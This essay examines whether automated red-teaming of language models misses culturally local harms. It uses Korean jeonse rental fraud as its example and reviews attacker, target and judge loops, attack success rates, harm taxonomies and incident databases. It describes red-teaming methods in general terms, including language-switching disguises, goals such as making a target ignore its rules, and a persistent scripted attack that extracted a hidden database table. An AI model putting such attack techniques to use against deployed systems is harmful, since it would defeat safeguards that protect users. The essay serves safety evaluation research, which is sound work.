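# Do Automated Red-Teaming Models Inherit the Cultural Blind Spots of Their Training?

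## What automated red-teaming is and where cultural assumptions can enter

Red-teaming means probing an AI system with adversarial inputs to find those that make it behave harmfully. Companies do it before they release a language model, and universities and government institutes do it too. People can write the test prompts and read the replies themselves. In automated red-teaming, a language model called the attacker model writes the prompts, and the system under test, called the target model, answers them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the state of the art as a mix of automated and manual attacks and warns that red teams sometimes fail to find vulnerabilities.

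Automation increases the number of attacks a red team can try, but whether it also increases their variety is disputed. Critics, including Gaikwad (2026) in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argue that an attacking model working from its developers' list of harms searches only where those developers already look. Judging that claim requires knowing how the search works and which parts of it people choose.

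### The attacker, the target and the judge

A round of automated red-teaming begins when someone picks a harm category, usually from a harm taxonomy, the written list of harms the test should cover. The attacker model writes a prompt designed to draw out that harm, and a script sends the prompt to the target and collects the response. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, then decides whether the response counts as harmful. The judge's score guides the attacker's next prompt, and the process repeats.

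Steering usually works in one of two ways. In the widely used method PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker model's weights stay fixed, and it rewrites its earlier prompt based on the target's response and the score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's weights so that prompts similar to those that scored well become more probable.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning at the chip company NVIDIA. The researchers took harmful goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and described each one in plain language to a large model. That model wrote specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for scoring responses. The examples and disguises went into 36,220 training instructions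 for a much smaller attacker model. In the best-performing setting, the attacker earned a reward of 1 for an attack that the judge marked as successful, 0 for a well-formed attack that failed, and −0.2 for output that contained no usable attack. After training, its attacks succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it had practised, up from about 34% before training. On goals held back from training, the success rate rose less, from about 21% to 29%.

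People designed this system and supplied the goals, and models did nearly everything else. Padmakumar and colleagues did not train or evaluate the attacker specifically for languages other than English. Some attacks were still in other languages, because the list of disguises included switching languages to get past the target's defences.

The design comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022). They had one language model write half a million questions to open conversations with a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. When they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to repeat one kind of question that worked, about what the chatbot would do if nobody could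 see it.

### Attack success rate

Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts whose responses the judge marks as harmful:

ASR = prompts with a response marked harmful ÷ prompts tried

Suppose a team tries 200 prompts about kinds of fraud familiar in the United States, and the judge marks 10 responses as harmful. The ASR is 5%. A colleague from Seoul then adds 50 prompts about a kind of fraud found in Korea, and 20 of them succeed. The ASR rises to 12% (30 out of 250), although the target has not changed. The 5% figure was accurate for the first 200 prompts but did not show how the target would respond to the other 50, and a figure of 0% would not have shown this either. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed."

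*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in statistical terms. An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the chance that an attack succeeds over some population of harmful requests. If the test prompts do not represent the population that matters, the ASR estimates the wrong quantity, and adding more prompts of the same sort makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

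Measured success rates also depend on how many attempts each request gets. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The higher-scoring method used the most promising of 392 sampled responses to each request, while its rival had only one response. Comparisons between languages can have the same problem if one language gets more attempts than another.

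Even a score of zero can result from the test itself. Padmakumar and colleagues found that both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero on some of the held-out goals because the model that prepared the attack instructions had changed the goal. The attacks therefore no longer matched what the detector was checking for.

### Four entry points for a cultural assumption

Cultural assumptions can enter most visibly through the harm list and the seed prompts, the example prompts from which an attacker starts its search. Whoever writes the list, or instructs a model to draft it, chooses topics based on their own idea of what can go wrong. To measure how much this kind of choice can matter, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and had a model rewrite them for three domains of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacker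 followed each version against five targets, producing 20,812 usable responses. Changing the domain named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1% against 18.7%), but examples and definitions were tied to particular templates, so their separate effect is uncertain.

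None of these variations concerned country or language, so the experiment is only indirect evidence on culture. The full statistical model also accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Within this design, though, the choice of topics affected the result nearly as much as the choice of system to test, so it is hard to treat that choice as a minor detail.

The attacker's prior is less visible. It is the set of probabilities that the model gives to different outputs before the search has rewarded any of them. Perez and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that a biased attacker writes more often about some groups and topics than about others, which limits the range of the test. They generated hundreds of thousands of prompts so that rare topics would turn up as well. This helps with uncommon topics, but it can still miss extremely rare ones. If an attacker would mention a given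 Korean lease arrangement once in a million prompts, there is about a 61% chance that it never does so in half a million. The judge would then have no prompts about the arrangement to reward, so training could not reinforce them.

Reinforcement learning does not by itself remove the prior either. To stop their attacker from collapsing onto a single question, Perez and colleagues penalised it for moving far from its initial word probabilities, which deliberately preserved part of the original distribution. A direct instruction corrects the prior more strongly, since an attacker given the name of the lease arrangement will write about it at once. The prior therefore has most influence over whatever the instructions leave unspecified. Feffer and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute the success of short instructions in their experiment to the room these leave for the attacker's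 prior.

Cultural assumptions can also enter through the way testers measure the variety of their prompts. Perez and colleagues measured overlap in wording between prompts. Padmakumar and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity between pairs. Neither measure was designed to detect differences in law or custom. Two frauds that rely on different property laws might be scored as near-duplicates. A familiar request might be counted as three different prompts if it is also rewritten as a poem and a film script. This matters most for methods that deliberately seek variety, such as curiosity-driven search, which rewards the attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones, and quality-diversity search, which keeps the best prompt for each combination of chosen features.

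Cultural assumptions can also enter through the judge, which has to recognise harmful output. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), an early attempt at red-teaming without a ready-made classifier, observed that research in the field rarely addressed the difficulty of classifying such output. Classification is even harder for local harms, which can be recognised only with knowledge of a place's law, norms, history or language use. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, includes a case in which a model falsely linked the May 18 Democratic Uprising, the 1980 pro-democracy uprising in Gwangju, to North Korea. A judge without knowledge of Korean history could mistake that claim for an ordinary statement of fact.

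Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for what such misses do to a score. If α is the true share of harmful responses, then the expected result is

expected ASR = (share of harmful responses caught × α) + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged × (1 − α)).

Suppose a target model responds harmfully to 20% of attacks in both English and Korean, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses in each language. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses in English but only half in Korean, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 22% in English and 14% in Korean. The target then looks safer in Korean only because the judge misses more harmful responses there.

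The size of the effect in practice has to be measured, and local reviewers do not always agree among themselves. In *Anecdoctoring*, a study of disinformation prompts for the United States and India (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025), two people familiar with each country and an automated judge scored a sample of responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two reviewers and the judge reached 0.962 on the American sample and 0.650 on the Indian one. The lower figure came from one Indian-sample reviewer who scored very conservatively, while the other agreed with the judge completely. The two reviewers differed mostly on where to set the threshold for harm.

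### Three kinds of missed failure

Reports of "cultural blind spots" in red-teaming often group together failures with different causes. Rental fraud in Korea helps to separate them. *Jeonse* is a Korean lease in which the tenant pays the landlord a large lump sum, usually in place of monthly rent, and gets it back when the lease ends. The deposit can be most of a household's savings, and a fraudster can collect it on a property with so much debt that the tenant is unlikely to get the money back.

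**A known harm in another language.** A tester directly translates an English request for help with a generic fraud into Korean. The target refuses the English version but complies with the Korean one. The harm was already on the list of harms to test for, and any judge that reads Korean can recognise it. The developers had not tested the language, and they can find the failure by translating their existing prompts. The attacks in other languages in the work of Padmakumar and colleagues were of this kind, using the foreign language to disguise a goal already on the list.

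In a **local harm**, the request exploits jeonse itself. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this case in *XL-SafetyBench*, a set of safety tests for ten country-language pairs, to argue that translating generic English prompts will never turn up a scam built around jeonse, because the English prompts do not contain it. Cuevas and colleagues make the same point about disinformation, which draws on local conflicts.

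To cover such harms, Choi and colleagues divided each of five broad harm categories into five subcategories common to all countries and five specific to each country. Models with web search proposed the country-specific subcategories and two native speakers ranked them, which is how jeonse fraud entered the Korean set. An attacker, a target and a judge then ran the usual loop to turn plain harmful requests into disguised ones, producing 450 prompts per country.

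A request can involve a local harm in any language. If someone asks about jeonse fraud in English, a tester or judge still has to know what jeonse is. A culturally adapted prompt, by contrast, keeps the original harmful intent but takes its people, laws and events from the local setting. A phishing message that names a Korean bank is more realistic than a translation, but it still tests a known harm, because anyone can see that it is phishing. *KSAFE-MM* makes a similar distinction between a set of prompts that moves shared risks into a Korean setting and a set that starts from sensitive topics in Korean sources.

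Cultural assumptions can also enter when the list of harms to test for omits a category. Suppose a list contains only requests made with bad intent. An honest tenant describes a jeonse contract and asks the model whether it looks safe. The contract is a fraud, but the model gives a reassuring answer that would be reasonable in a country where a deposit is a month's rent. The tenant signs and loses the money. The list has no entry for bad advice to a victim, so attackers are not instructed to look for it, and a judge that checks for compliance with malicious requests would not flag the answer. A translated test would miss the failure, and so would a Korean-speaking attacker that knew lease fraud thoroughly but kept to the list. Someone would have to add the missing category. Gaikwad therefore proposes measuring how efficiently a method searches a fixed list separately from how quickly testers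 find categories that nobody had catalogued.

Whether something counts as a local harm or a missing category depends on how finely the list of harms is divided. Under criminal activities, Choi and colleagues use five subcategories across countries: phone phishing, deepfake pornography, online drug trafficking, cryptocurrency scams and trade in personal data. Jeonse fraud belongs under the heading but fits none of the five. A workable rule is to call a category missing only when no entry, however broad, would let a judge mark the response as harmful. By that rule, jeonse fraud is a local harm because it falls under criminal activities, while the reassuring answer to the tenant falls under a missing category. The rule is limited because some exercises set no list. Feffer and colleagues cite one whose instruction was to make the AI behave badly. No category can be missing from an instruction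 that broad, so the range of the test depends on what the attacker thinks of and what the judge can recognise.

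## The argument that attackers search only where their makers look, and the replies

The claim that automated attackers share their makers' blind spots is a response to good results for automation. Gaikwad grants that automated methods beat people on the usual tests, but objects to some readers' conclusion that human testers are becoming dispensable. The objection depends on what the results measured, so this section presents them first.

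### The case for automation

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a public platform where users practise attacks on language models. In each of 30 challenges, users had to extract a secret string from a system built around a language model. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Within the first group, those who automated everything succeeded 76.9% of the time, and those who combined scripts with manual work succeeded 63.1% of the time.

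One challenge shows that the advantage of automated attacks comes from persistence. A chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table named "concessions". An automated session sent 614 requests with small variations, and the last one asked for "confessions" inside a comment. The chatbot replied that it could not permit the request and then printed the table. Mulla and colleagues argue that a person would have given up after a few dozen failures. They compare the shift to automation with web security, where scanning tools took over much of the search for common flaws.

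Persistence may explain a large part of the difference. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, and only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 8 attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always produce one. This is only a rough guide, because the challenges varied widely in difficulty. The researchers also identified automated sessions partly by their number of requests, and users chose when to write a script, usually on harder challenges.

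It still makes practical sense for a team with a fixed goal to automate the search for it. But the designers of each challenge had decided in advance what counted as success, so no user could have discovered a harm that the designers had not thought of. "Automated" also referred to scripts that people wrote and ran, not to an attacker model that chooses its own prompts. Mulla and colleagues suggest having people find promising lines of attack and then using automation to explore the variations. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise recommends automation as a complement to human judgement, and notes that the field has no standard way to measure success.

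### The premises and their history

Gaikwad uses the term threat model for the harms, attack types and settings that a test covers. The argument has three premises:

1. A threat model reflects the people who wrote it. At present, according to Gaikwad, that means English, American and British law, and Western institutions.
2. A test built from a threat model rarely turns up harms that the threat model omits.
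3. An automated attacker cannot work out from inside the threat model that a category is missing.

Gaikwad concludes that a better attacker will search the existing list more thoroughly but won't make it longer. Extending the list takes evaluators who know the places where people will use the system. This conclusion depends on two further premises that Gaikwad argues for separately. The first is that the omissions follow a pattern, affecting mostly non-English and non-Western users. The second is that no other process, such as reports from the field, fills them in.

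The first premise predates Gaikwad's note. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compared red-teaming with early content moderation on social media. Platforms first asked their own engineers to judge harmful content, and the engineers often underestimated harms to women, racial minorities and people with stigmatised sexual identities. Gillespie and colleagues observe that red teams have similarly developed their own lists of harms inside companies, and that the companies rarely explain how they choose what to include. They offer this as a historical parallel and did no new empirical work for it. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a workshop proposal by Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2024), also suggests that testers' identities and organisations may influence AI systems in unexpected ways.

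Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six published exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. They concluded that the choice of team biased which risks the exercise investigated. They extended the point to exercises where language models attack, because developers train the classifiers that detect offensive replies on existing datasets, which cover only certain kinds of offence. Gaikwad adds the third premise, that improving the search will not correct this omission.

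Gaikwad relies heavily on tests across languages to support the second premise. In one, non-English conversations of several turns produced up to 195% more safety failures than single English prompts, but this comparison changes the length of the conversation as well as the language. Gaikwad's own test, in six languages, used translations of an existing English list. Both tests show that testing in English can understate failures. But the harms in the translated test were already on the list, and an automatic pipeline found the failures once it was set to translate, so evidence that the list omits something has to come from elsewhere. A benchmark that Gaikwad cites, built from the queries of 155 African specialists, is more relevant to that question.

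The third premise is ambiguous. If "inside the threat model" means that the judge rewards only listed harms, the premise is true almost by definition. If it means only that the attacker receives a list of categories, the premise is a factual claim and could be false. Jeonse fraud, the Korean rental scam, fits under the broad heading "criminal activities", so an attacker might find it on its own and be rewarded, even if whoever wrote the heading had never heard of it. The attacker could not be rewarded in the same way for eliciting bad advice to an honest tenant, which no heading covers.

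### Bank fraud, drug trials and pulse oximeters

Gaikwad supports the argument with precedents from two older fields, the first of which is banking. In 1992 hundreds of British bank customers sued over cash-machine withdrawals that they denied making, and their side hired the computer scientist Ross Anderson as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals and studied statements from victims. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he reported that designers had prepared for criminals with the skills of a government intelligence agency, while most of the actual fraud exploited badly implemented systems and poor management. For example, some bank staff simply stole customers' cards and PINs.

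In Gaikwad's view, the designers missed this because their mathematical training had taught them to look for mathematical attacks. Researchers with other backgrounds then found new categories of attack, such as the side-channel attack, which recovers a secret key by measuring the time or electric current that a device uses. Years of improvement in automated codebreaking had not produced an attack of this kind.

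Anderson's own explanation was somewhat different. He blamed the lack of public information about how systems failed and the assumptions that companies had borrowed from the military. He had designed cryptographic equipment for the financial sector in the 1980s, so he was hardly an outsider, but in 1992 he could talk to victims and thieves. The papers that Gaikwad cites for side channels and a related attack appeared at CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT, cryptographers' own conferences. The episode is therefore good evidence that experts need information from the field, but weaker evidence that only outsiders can supply the missing category.

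The second precedent is medical. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, had a similar problem because manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* describes a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues, which found that oximeters read above 92% when true blood oxygen was below 88% two to three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, also found that the error is likely more common in Black patients, but found too little evidence for firm conclusions about unequal effects on their care.

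In both medical cases, doctors already knew about the harm, whether side effects or low oxygen, but had failed to run the same checks on a wider population. That resembles failing to test for a known harm in another language. The bank frauds are closer to a missing category, because designers had prepared for the wrong kind of crime.

Language models also differ from all of these tests because they may contain information that their developers lack. Trial data from men cannot show how a drug affects women, and a program that looks for weaknesses in a cipher has no information about dishonest bank clerks. But a language model may have been trained on Korean news reports about jeonse fraud that its developers have never read, so that information could be available to the search without an outside evaluator supplying it.

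But available information can go unused for a long time. As *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* recounts, Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005, fifteen years before the study by Sjoding and colleagues, that some oximeters overestimated oxygen in dark-skinned volunteers. The medical precedent therefore gives some support to the idea that nobody will examine what a test's designers left out unless they have a reason to, but little to the idea that the test cannot reach it.

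### The strong claim and the weak claim

These two ideas lead to a strong claim about automated red-teaming, that an attacker cannot reach local harms, and a weak claim, that it rarely reaches them unless someone tells it to.

The strong claim needs a barrier that instructions do not remove. The attacker might know nothing about the harm, or might be unable to write a convincing prompt about it. The barrier can also lie outside the attacker. In a simple model of the search, the chance that one attempt earns a reward is

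P(reward) = p × c × d

where p is the chance that the attacker writes about the harm, c is the chance that the target then responds harmfully, and d is the chance that the judge recognises the harmful response. If d is zero, the search never earns a reward for that harm, even if the attacker knows everything about it. The strong claim can therefore be true of a whole system whose attacker is well informed.

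The weak claim requires only a low p. It rests on the first two premises and the assumption that an attacker's prior favours familiar settings when the instructions leave the setting open. It does not require the third premise, and it can hold even for a model that knows Korea in detail. If the attacker mentions jeonse once in a million prompts, a tester needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If an instruction raises the rate to one in a hundred, about 300 prompts are enough.

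Gaikwad words the third premise as a strong claim, but one of the proposed tests for it compares the rates at which attackers and local evaluators find harms, which fits the weak claim better. If only the weak claim holds, developers can close much of the gap by changing their instructions, but if the strong claim holds, they need different judges, different source material or people from the places concerned. Researchers could distinguish between the two claims by running the same attacker with and without an instruction that names the place, and having people who know the place score both sets of responses.

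### What models know, and what developers can add

Supporters of automation can answer that nobody has to know about jeonse in advance. A script could go through every country and ask a model which harms depend on that country's laws and customs. Choi and colleagues similarly had models propose country-specific harms for their benchmark. This is a good reply to the strong claim, at least for harms that people have written about.

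It answers Gaikwad less fully. Choi and colleagues, not the attacker, decided that local harms mattered and chose the countries, and they had native speakers rank the proposals. Gaikwad also points to signals that English-trained systems tend to lose, such as slang, local euphemisms, religious references and the mixing of two languages in one sentence. Some of these change quickly or leave little written trace, and a model's general knowledge of a country may not include them. Even so, if models can draft the list, local people would be needed more to judge and edit it than to write it, which takes less of their time.

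News articles can also add categories to such lists. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news articles from 27 countries and used GPT-4o, a language model, to produce 47,731 summaries of the negative effects of AI that the articles described. When the researchers categorised a sample of the summaries, they found 16 categories missing from an existing risk taxonomy, including over-reliance on AI, environmental risks, and mental and emotional risks. Over-reliance might cover the reassuring answer to the tenant with a fraudulent contract.

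So a harm list can be extended, and automation can do much of the work. The new categories are broad, however, and none is specific to one country. Societal risks had the largest share of articles in all six regions that Allaham and colleagues compared, ranging from 43.0% to 55.6%. They suggest that shared habits in the English-language press may explain part of that similarity, and their sample contained nothing from Latin America. Gaikwad can accept this result, since it involved new source material and people who noticed that the old categories did not fit. The remaining disagreement is about who chooses the material and who decides what is missing.

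Another objection is that "Western" may be the wrong word for the prior. Researchers now build many attackers on models from Chinese companies, whose training text and safety rules may reflect different assumptions. But the first premise is only that a threat model reflects its authors, wherever they live, and a Chinese base model gives no particular reason to expect good coverage of Nigeria or Bangladesh. An attacker built on one may also use an English harm list and be scored by a judge trained on English. Each component needs its own description, because "Western" may fit some better than others.

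Human testers have blind spots too. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues describes crowdworkers who, with limited time, kept returning to the same kind of risk because harmful output was easy to produce there. They may have left more complex risks untested. Human testing therefore doesn't guarantee wide coverage, and it would be unfair to compare automation with an ideal human team. Gaikwad's own reasoning also implies that a tester from Lagos may overlook something obvious in Seoul.

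The best answer is that an organiser can choose people whose blind spots differ. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and Gillespie and colleagues see the event as evidence that a wider range of people can take part than most company teams include. They add that such events depend on unpaid work and the goodwill of AI companies, and that asking marginalised people to describe their marginalisation can become exploitative. Running many copies of one attacker avoids those problems but gives less variety, unless someone varies the instructions or the underlying models. Gaikwad argues for evaluators who know different settings, so simply using humans would not be enough.

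### Reports of real incidents

Gaikwad considers the strongest reply to be that developers do not have to foresee every harm, because people will report failures once a system is in use, and developers can then add those failures to their harm lists or safety training. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, and supports the point by comparing two tests. In 2023, researchers attacking GPT-4 in languages with little training data had a 79% success rate, compared with about 9% for the non-English prompts in Gaikwad's own later test. The later test used a different model, so the comparison cannot show how much of the fall came from reported incidents.

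The objection is that some harms never enter the process. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a harm and a public incident database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as a failure of AI, a record must survive, and the record must reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, which must fit the database's definition of an incident.

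Biases at these steps multiply. Suppose 80% of harms in one country pass each step, and 60% in another. About 26% of the first country's harms would reach the database, but only 5% of the second's. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the company eventually replaces the system without anyone naming the problem.

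Researchers widely describe a skew towards English in incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues write that databases built from news reports tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news and trade media. They warn more generally that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports that three major repositories rely heavily on English sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations.

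These descriptions support Gaikwad's objection, but they do not show how many harms are missing or where. English-language reporting is also not limited to English-speaking countries, as the news sample from 27 countries shows. A count by country would not settle the question either, because the number of recorded incidents depends on how many people in a place use AI, how often it harms them, and how often anyone reports the harm. Some contributors to the AI Incident Database already use machine translation to find foreign reports. Still, 123 named people supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so its coverage depends heavily on what a small group reads.

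Getting into a database does not guarantee a correction either. Richards and colleagues found that after the AI Incident Database began recording responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents had an official response from a developer or deployer. This figure would miss any problems that companies fixed without saying so. Companies also have their own sources of feedback, such as the thumbs-down button in ChatGPT, which do not depend on journalists' interest. These might be much less skewed towards English, but Gillespie and colleagues note that it is unclear how such feedback reaches the people who design the system.

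Legal duties to report could help, but as of May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found them only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. All were narrow, and the two state laws covered only the most severe events at a few frontier developers.

The bank frauds show how much complaint rules can matter. British banks told customers who reported false withdrawals that they were lying, mistaken or victims of their own relatives, and the lack of central complaint records hid the patterns of fraud. In June 1992 a British minister put errors at no more than two in three million transactions. The estimate rose to 1 in 34,000 under pressure from the lawsuit, and Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000. In the United States, banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove fraud by the customer, and Anderson thought this had encouraged better security. Faster corrections would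 have done little for British customers whose complaints the banks rejected.

### Three results that would refute the argument

Gaikwad names three findings that would count against the argument. The first, which would refute the third premise, is that an automated attacker confined to an English-centred harm list found local harms in non-Western settings as often as evaluators from those settings did. A fair test would give the attacker and the evaluators the same target and a comparable number of attempts, and use judges who know the setting. An attacker that succeeds only after someone tells it about Korean leases would not meet Gaikwad's condition, although it would count against the strong claim.

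The second would be finding that the harms English tests miss are spread randomly across languages and jurisdictions. Gaikwad describes the six-language test as a first check of this prediction, since equal failure rates in English and the other languages would have counted against it. But it is a weak test of missing categories, because a model with less safety training in Yoruba than in English could fail more often in Yoruba even if the harm list were complete. A better test would first separate translated requests, local harms and missing categories, and then check whether the last two cluster in particular places.

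The third would be incident reporting with no skew in language or access, with developers acting on non-English harms as quickly as English ones. The accounts of the databases are already evidence that reporting is skewed, but they describe which harms get recorded, not how quickly developers act on them. Measuring that would require records from inside the companies. If reporting turned out to be even, Gaikwad would lose the answer to the incident-feedback reply, but the third premise would still depend on the first test.

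## The record of what attackers are built from: training text, seed prompts and harm categories

Gaikwad's first premise is that threat models reflect their authors. Readers can partly check this in research papers, which often name the models that write the attacks, print the instructions those models follow and list the harms they look for. These details can show that an attacker's inputs lean towards English or a few countries, but not that the attacks it writes do too, because a model can also write about places its instructions never mention.

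### Training text

The claim about training text concerns the base model, the general-purpose language model that researchers turn into an attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as their base model and a much larger Qwen3 model to write the seed prompts. They do not report how much of Qwen3's training text was in English, Chinese or any other language. The developer's nationality is weak evidence of that mix, since a Chinese company can train a model largely on English text.

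Knowing each language's share of the training text would also answer only part of the question. If Korean makes up 1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the model has still processed 100 billion tokens of Korean, probably including many accounts of jeonse fraud. That much text would be evidence against the strong claim, that an attacker cannot reach the harm. The 1% share matters more for the weak claim, because it may affect how often the model writes about Korea when nobody mentions the country. The share is only a rough guide even to that, because English text includes news from Seoul and Lagos, and developers use different text in the later stages of training, when they teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

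Developers' reports show a clearer gap in safety work. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Of the 24 models with a published system report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 had reports describing safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Some companies may have done this work without reporting it.

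### Seeds and goals in a 2026 attacker

The NVIDIA attacker can be checked in detail because Padmakumar and colleagues printed both its goals and its instructions. Of the 15 goals used in training, 12 concern abusive or sexual language, such as insults, threats, bullying and slurs. The other three are to obtain Windows 10 product keys, to obtain codes for testing antivirus software, and to make the target ignore its own rules. The six goals held back from training all concern software, including malware and code that relies on nonexistent packages.

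The attacker's modest improvement on held-out goals therefore measures transfer from mostly abusive language to software security, not from one country's harms to another's. Neither list mentions fraud of any kind, so neither would have directed the attacker toward jeonse fraud. The method is designed to accept any goal described in plain language, so a user could add jeonse fraud as a new goal, but they would first have to know about jeonse.

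One broad training goal is to elicit an ethnic slur, but slurs differ from place to place. Yong and colleagues cite "banana", which people in South-East Asia use to disparage someone of Asian descent who seems to have adopted Western values. During training, the judge used five yes-or-no questions that the larger Qwen3 model had written for each goal. A question about whether a response contains a slur is useful only if the judge can recognize local slurs.

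The seeds came from two templates. One was used to get 100 specific examples of a goal from the larger model, and the other to get 20 ways to disguise a request. Nothing in the printed templates would have pushed the model towards examples from different countries. Prompts can then end up with American details. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a prompt about leaking a user's home address included one in Maplewood, Illinois, though a single address proves little about tens of thousands of prompts.

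These seeds matter because the trained attacker tended to follow them. Reinforcement learning did not add variety of its own, and successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied, as measured by embedding similarity, than those from the best trained ones. The researchers then tried an extra reward for attacks that differed from a reference set written by the untrained model. In one run this increased both variety and success on held-out goals, but training collapsed with the settings that had otherwise worked best. Much of the variety thus came from the model that wrote the seeds, so its prior may matter more than the attacker's.

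Padmakumar and colleagues did not train or evaluate in languages other than English, or examine how the base model's strengths in different languages affect the attacks. The record shows that this attacker's development centred on English and that its harm list had no local entries, but not how often its attacks were set in the United States or anywhere else.

### Company policies and reused benchmarks

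Many harm lists are based on company usage policies, the rules about what customers may not do with a model. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traced the categories of three leading safety benchmarks to their sources. The 11 categories of HEx-PHI follow policies from OpenAI and Meta. HarmBench, which researchers often use to compare automated attacks, has seven categories based on four company policies and research on misuse. SALAD-Bench combines eight earlier benchmarks and sorts their prompts using an earlier taxonomy and the policies of OpenAI and Meta.

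A developer has good reason to test whether its model breaks the company's own rules, but other researchers then reuse the list as a general definition of harm. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Ten reused existing datasets and often adopted their definitions of harm too. One participant considered a dataset representative because it contained examples from every category of an existing taxonomy, a test that can't detect categories missing from the taxonomy itself.

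People who write new datasets can also introduce a cultural filter. A participant in Israel described building a dataset about social stigmas. His team collected stigmas by asking people and reviewing research papers, then kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to "people who live in the US." A stigma found only in Israel or India would probably have failed that test. This is unusually direct evidence for Gaikwad's premise, although it concerns one dataset. It also shows that a filter can favour the United States even when the person applying it works elsewhere.

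Some participants changed or replaced existing lists of harms. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Another collected users' attempts to manipulate a chatbot and sorted them into six types of risk, instead of starting from fixed categories. This can reveal harms nobody had listed, but the researcher still has to recognise them and decide how to group them. Some Korean benchmarks reuse English categories, while an exercise led from Singapore produced a bias taxonomy for nine countries.

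### A taxonomy from three jurisdictions

The AIR taxonomy, described in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), is the best example of a harm list that does not express only a Western view. It draws on eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and mainland China, and on 16 policies from nine AI developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu. Researchers read the documents line by line, without using language models, and recorded each risk that was explicitly named. This gave 314 narrow categories, grouped under 45 broader ones.

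The wider range of documents changed the list. Categories such as "subverting state authority" come mainly from Chinese regulations and company policies, while "misrepresenting voting qualifications" is closer to European and American concerns. Under a shared heading about celebrating suffering, the French company Mistral prohibits denial of atrocities such as the Holocaust, while DeepSeek and Baidu prohibit whitewashing acts of war or aggression. The taxonomy includes caste among its 20 characteristics protected from discrimination. Government documents also added harms that none of the company policies covered, such as damage to workers' rights and conditions, which appears in a 2023 US executive order.

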